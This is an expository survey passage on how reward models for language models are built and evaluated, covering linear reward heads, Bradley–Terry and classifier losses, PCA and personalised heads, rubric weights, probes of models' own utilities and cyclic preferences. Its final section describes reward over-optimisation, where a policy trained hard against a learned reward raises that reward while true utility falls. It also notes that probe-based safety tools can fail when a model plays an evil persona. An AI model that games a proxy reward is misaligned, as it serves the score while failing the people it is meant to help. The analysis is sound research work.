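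*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility under the policy a method chooses. The best guarantee any method can give is a distortion of about β/2, where β describes how reliably people choose the better of two options. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose the best option over the worst 99 per cent of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6. A policy with this guarantee could therefore provide less than half the highest possible average utility.

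*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of all comparisons. This policy may choose at random between several answers. The size of the distortion is still partly an open question for the usual method of training on a pooled reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* also notes that a high average isn't enough for a population with different values, because a policy can achieve it while treating some people badly.

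## Linear reward functions in language models

Unlike a market researcher, who can list the attributes of a camera before a survey starts, the developers of a chatbot can't list in advance everything that makes an answer good, so they use a neural network to supply the features. The last step of the reward model is still usually a weighted sum of these features.

### From an answer to a score

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. To score an answer y to a prompt x, the reward model processes the two together and uses the list for the final token as the feature vector, written φ(x, y). In Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, this vector has 4,096 entries. A final linear layer, the *reward head*, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

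r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y).

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers add a head to a pretrained language model and train the whole model on comparisons with the logistic loss.

If developers keep the network fixed and learn only w, the problem is the same as with the job offers. Each comparison gives a difference vector d = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), where y⁺ is the preferred answer, and any linear classifier through the origin can find the weights. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this method to a 1973 paper by Springall, who assumed that a competitor's strength was a weighted sum of its features. A ranking SVM would use the same difference vectors but replace the logistic loss with the hinge loss.

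If we train the network as well as the head, the features change with every training step, so the score is no longer linear in fixed features and the loss is no longer convex. The head also matters much less, because we could fix w at almost any non-zero value and the network could still learn to place better answers farther along that direction.

### Scores for different prompts

Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. If we add a function of the prompt alone to the reward, both answers gain the same amount and the difference between them stays the same, which is also why the job seeker's age cancelled. Suppose two poems written for one prompt score 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score 8 and 7. Adding 10 to the scores of both poems would fit the raters' choices equally well, so we can't conclude that the medical answer scoring 7 is better than the poem scoring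 3.

A developer who only wants the best of several answers to one prompt can ignore this. It becomes a problem if she discards every answer below a fixed score, because the cutoff may be strict for some prompts and lenient for others.

Sun, Shen and Ton suggest asking raters to compare answers to different prompts. They argue that this makes the labels more accurate, because two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good. If answer quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the better answer about 67 per cent of the time. With a variance of 10, they do so 84 per cent of the time. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality.

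Sun, Shen and Ton used an existing "golden" reward model instead of human raters in these experiments. The model gives every answer a number, so it can always compare a poem with medical advice, a comparison that a person may find meaningless. If the golden model had itself learned only from comparisons within prompts, its training data would provide no basis for comparing its scores for one prompt with its scores for another.

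### An ordinary classifier in place of Bradley–Terry

A reward model only has to put answers in the right order to choose the best one. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore tried a simpler method that ignores the pairing. They labelled the preferred answer in each pair "won" and the other "lost", trained an ordinary classifier on single answers, and used its output, before conversion to a probability, as the reward. This works if better answers win more often against the answers they are compared with. It could fail if good answers were mostly compared with even better ones, because many good answers would then be labelled "lost".

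The study tested both methods in more than 12,000 runs on three language models and fine-tuned versions of them, with one set of prompts about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each test prompt, the learned reward model selected the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the golden model then scored that answer. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models with every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

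This result is surprising because the simulated errors became rarer as the gap grew, exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, so a wrong model of the errors can't explain why it performed worse. We also can't tell from the experiments which loss suits a linear head, because the Bradley–Terry models were small neural networks on top of fixed features, and the classifiers were either the same kind of network or combinations of decision trees.

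### What a weight on a learned feature means

A weight of 0.17 on home days would at least refer to home days. The entries of φ have no such names, and we can change them without changing any score. Suppose the reward is c + 0.2l, where c measures the content of an answer and l its length. Another network might store c + l and l instead of c and l. The same reward is then

1 × (c + l) − 0.8 × l,

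so the weight on length has gone from 0.2 to −0.8, although both reward models rank all answers identically. Only the whole function w·φ has a meaning that survives such changes.

The reward function may mix content with style. If the correct answers in the training data are also the longer ones, the comparisons can't separate correctness from length, just as they couldn't separate a flat's area from its number of rooms. With flats, an analyst can at least see which features vary together. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) similarly warns that when one language model writes all the training answers, the reward model may learn that model's style instead of the content. The study therefore tests its reward models on 799 pairs written by a different model.

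Such shortcuts reduce accuracy more on some tests than on others. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model, averages 90.3 per cent across the categories of three general benchmarks. The model gets 61.0 per cent on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs in which superficial features often point to the wrong answer. The pairs are also hard in other ways, so style doesn't account for the whole drop. But a language model that judged the same pairs by criteria people had written for each prompt got 83.1 per cent, so a good judge can find the right answer for most of them.

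Researchers can interpret a learned direction w by comparing it with directions for known concepts. They collect texts that differ in, say, politeness, average the differences between their feature vectors, and measure the angle between that average and w. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this with eleven concepts in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They found that the concept directions depended on which language model had written the texts, and that this effect was larger than the alignments they were trying to measure. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an alignment can be much larger than chance would produce and still describe a tiny part of the reward.

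### Splitting difference vectors into directions

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to the difference vectors of 550,000 comparisons in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They treated each direction as a separate reward head, hoping that each would measure a different quality, such as safety or humour.

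They justify this with a derivation in which, for small gaps, the best weight vector under the logistic loss solves the equation that defines the principal directions. The derivation appears to contain a sign error. It works only if a comparison's influence rises with the gap w·d, but under the logistic loss the influence falls. With the sign corrected, the best weight vector is zero when the difference vectors average zero, as they assume.

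PCA hardly uses people's choices. It depends on products of the entries of d, which are the same for d and −d, so reversing every choice would leave all the directions unchanged. For the man's three choices between jobs, the first direction is about (1, −0.45) because the offers differed most in salary. Neither this direction nor its opposite fits all three choices, but the SVM's weights, (1, 2), do.

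The average difference vector is an even simpler direction, and it does depend on the choices. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) computes it from a language model's internal activations and uses it to steer the model's answers. For the man, the average difference vector points along (4, 1), which puts one of his three choices in the wrong order.

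If the principal directions help, it must be mainly because of how Luo and colleagues combined them. They took the first 100 heads, tested each on a few comparisons about one quality, such as humour, and gave more weight to heads with a lower loss. The table shows the accuracy on other comparisons about the same quality, averaged over the qualities in each benchmark.

| Network and benchmark | Comparisons used to adapt | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 PCA heads |
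|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 5 | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 5 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 15 | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 15 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The random column gives the better of two ways of drawing random heads. It is a fairer comparison for PCA than the single head, which didn't adapt to the quality at all. In the first row, 13.4 of the 18.6 points of improvement came from adapting random directions. PCA added the other 5.2, so it seems to find useful directions. One possible reason is that both networks were already reward models, whose training tends to separate good answers from bad ones. But PCA also beat random heads on an ordinary language model, by 6 points on RewardBench and 17 on RPR.

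*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls the components interpretable, but Luo and colleagues say they didn't examine what each head measures. With Gemma-2B, head 9 got 96 per cent of the humour comparisons right, the best result of the 100 heads. Choosing the best head on the test data exaggerates its accuracy, but only modestly, since the best of 100 heads guessing at random would get about 64 per cent of 80 comparisons right. Head 9 also tied for first place on user-friendliness, which is a better reason not to call it the humour head.

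### A reward head for each user

With PCA, the comparisons used for adaptation all concerned one quality. A real user's choices mix many. Several methods give each user her own head by combining a small number of shared directions,

r = φ·(V wᵤ),

where the columns of V are the shared directions and wᵤ holds user u's weights. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, requires these weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also learns good starting weights for new users, and *PerSPL* (2026) adds the model's own guesses about unlabelled answers to each user's few comparisons.

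Eldagla and colleagues split wᵤ into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, and penalised both. López and colleagues' pooled SVM for consumer surveys had nearly the same structure. Setting the deviations to zero shows how much they contribute. Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. The original reward head predicted 64.0 per cent of new choices, and their method predicted 67.0 per cent. Removing the personal deviations changed this by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shared part.

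LoRe did worse than the original head, at about 61 per cent, although it fitted 99.5 per cent of the training comparisons. Bose and colleagues had reported better results, but Eldagla and colleagues say that an error in the released data processing affected those results.

The personal deviations didn't help with new users either. With five comparisons from a new user, adding a deviation made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared direction alone, and it never made them better with up to 50 comparisons. On PRISM, a dataset from a more international group of participants, a user's own direction again predicted their choices no better than a stranger's direction did.

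Such a null result could mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To check, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 users with very different preferences. One shared direction predicted 52 per cent of their choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore find strong differences that are linear in the features. Real differences may be weaker, or the network may not represent them as directions.

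More encouraging results often come from simulated users. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that its reward model adapted well from 50 examples per user, while two similar models got worse. Its five simulated users were weighted sums of ten existing reward models, so a weighted sum was bound to describe them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) instead changes weights inside the network for each user. This changes the features, so a user's taste is no longer a single vector that we could compare with someone else's.

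### Weights on named criteria

Sun, Li and colleagues went back to features with names. A language model looked at pairs of answers and wrote down criteria that distinguished the better one, which produced a bank of about 1,000. For each criterion i, another call to the model judges both answers and returns a number zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25, which is positive if the first answer is better. The first answer wins if

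F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ

is positive. The weights wᵢ are non-negative and the same for all prompts. The factors αᵢ(x) depend on the prompt and are zero for most criteria, so a rule about computer code has no effect on a question about safety.

*Support Vector Rubrics* uses a logistic loss, and its link to SVMs is an analogy. After each round of training, the program collects "support pairs", the comparisons it gets wrong or only narrowly right, and writes new criteria to distinguish the two responses in each pair.

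With the six highest-weighted criteria for each prompt, the method scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, almost the same as the criteria people had written. The same language model scored 59.0 per cent when it wrote its own criteria for each prompt. Weighting the six selected criteria equally reduced accuracy to 64.3 per cent, so Dawes's finding that equal weights often do well doesn't carry over to this case. On the three general benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2 per cent, barely more than the 87.0 per cent the language model achieved by judging the answers directly.

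These weights are easier to read than the entries of a reward head, but each one applies to a language model's judgment on a criterion, which may differ from a person's. The trade-off rates also change with the prompt, because α does. A criterion can also be missing. In one example, a user asked for a polished version of a text about himself. The program ranked a list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because it had criteria for clear structure but none for whether the answer did what the user asked.

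### Utilities inside a language model

Researchers have also fitted utilities to choices that language models make themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a version of the Thurstone–Mosteller model that gives each outcome its own mean utility and variance. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random answers.

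They then trained *linear probes*, which predict these utilities as a weighted sum of the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain much of the information needed to predict the choices, although this doesn't prove that the model uses that information to choose.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between tasks and used the choices to fit a utility to each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict these utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. It stayed above 0.8 when they left a whole topic out of the training data. A probe on a separate text-processing model, which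 could only pick up what the tasks were about, predicted the utilities less accurately.

They then added the probe's weight vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Gemma chose the first task between 1 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction and strength of the change. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

The meaning of this vector can change with the character Gemma plays. Harmless tasks scored higher on it than harmful ones under Gemma's normal behaviour, but lower when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. The vector also separated true statements from false ones, though it was not trained to do so. Gilg and colleagues warn that safety tools based on such probes could fail when a model takes on a different character.

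Mazeika and colleagues also calculated trade-off rates by fitting curves of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives saved in different countries. They concluded that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates describe a model's answers to forced hypothetical questions and don't measure what people value. Mazeika and colleagues caution against confusing a model's own preferences with a reward model that developers train on human choices.

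### Scoring pairs instead of single answers

Any reward model that gives each answer one number cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooled comparisons can contain such cycles even if every rater is consistent, because each preference can be held by a different majority. A model can represent cycles if it instead learns a function q(A, B) of both answers, which is positive when people prefer A. Benavoli notes that economists have long used such functions for cyclic preferences. A utility function u is the special case q(A, B) = u(A) − u(B).

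The function can still be linear in its weights. With two features per answer, one possibility is

q(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

which changes sign when we swap the answers, as it should. For A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), this gives about 0.87 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. No weighted sum of the two features could fit all three.

A function of two options generally needs one weight for each pair of features, so 4,096 features require about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear utility function. Benavoli also points out that a function of two options has to learn from the data that preferences are mostly consistent, while a utility function assumes it. Finding the best of 500 answers takes 499 comparisons if there are no cycles, but 124,750 if we have to check every pair. If the top answers form a cycle, none of them beats all the others, and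 we need another rule to choose among them, such as the random choice in Nash learning.

*Support Vector Rubrics* suggests how much accuracy might be gained by allowing cycles. Its usual version judges two answers side by side, so its verdicts could form a cycle. When Sun, Li and colleagues scored each answer separately and subtracted the results, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8 to 79.7 per cent. This difference of 3.1 points may not be due to cycles. Differences between answers may be easier to detect when both are judged together, just as people made fewer errors when they compared two circles than when they estimated the area of each.

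### Training hard against a learned reward

Developers use a reward model to change how a language model answers. As *VRM* (2026) describes, they usually maximise

average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the original. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt has no effect on this, so the arbitrary level of the scores does no harm here.

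A smaller β allows more change, and with a linear reward the change can grow without limit. Suppose the lengths of the original answers to a question are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 100. Raters compared answers of ordinary length and tended to prefer the longer one, so the learned reward is 0.5 per hundred words. Multiplying this distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by 0.5/β hundred words and leaves its spread unchanged. Suppose also that readers' true utility is −(length − 4)², with length in hundreds of words, so they like 400 words best.

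| β | Average length | Average learned reward | Average true utility | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 200 words | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 300 words | 1.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 400 words | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 700 words | 3.5 | −10 | 12.5 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true utility peaks and then falls below its starting value. A reward model that learns its own features can learn a peak, but only if the raters have seen answers beyond it. Features that the reward omits can get worse, like the unmeasured attributes on the content website.

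In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. As they optimised a smaller, learned reward more strongly, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

A gentler way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward that any policy can reach for a given KL, and finds in experiments that best-of-N comes close to this limit. The limit applies to the learned reward, which may differ from what people want. If no two answers tie, the KL of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.2 for the 500 answers that Sun, Shen and Ton generated. Matching the KL in the last row of the table would require about 730,000 answers.

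At this moderate distance, learned rewards usually improved the golden score in Sun, Shen and Ton's experiments. They often failed to when each training comparison was between two answers of middling, nearly equal quality. Random pairs were almost as close in quality, so the failure may also affect real data. The golden model is only a stand-in for people, and picking from 500 finished answers optimizes a reward less strongly than training a policy does. Sun, Li and colleagues tested their named criteria only on fixed pairs of answers, so we don't know whether those criteria would hold up better when a language model learns to satisfy them.
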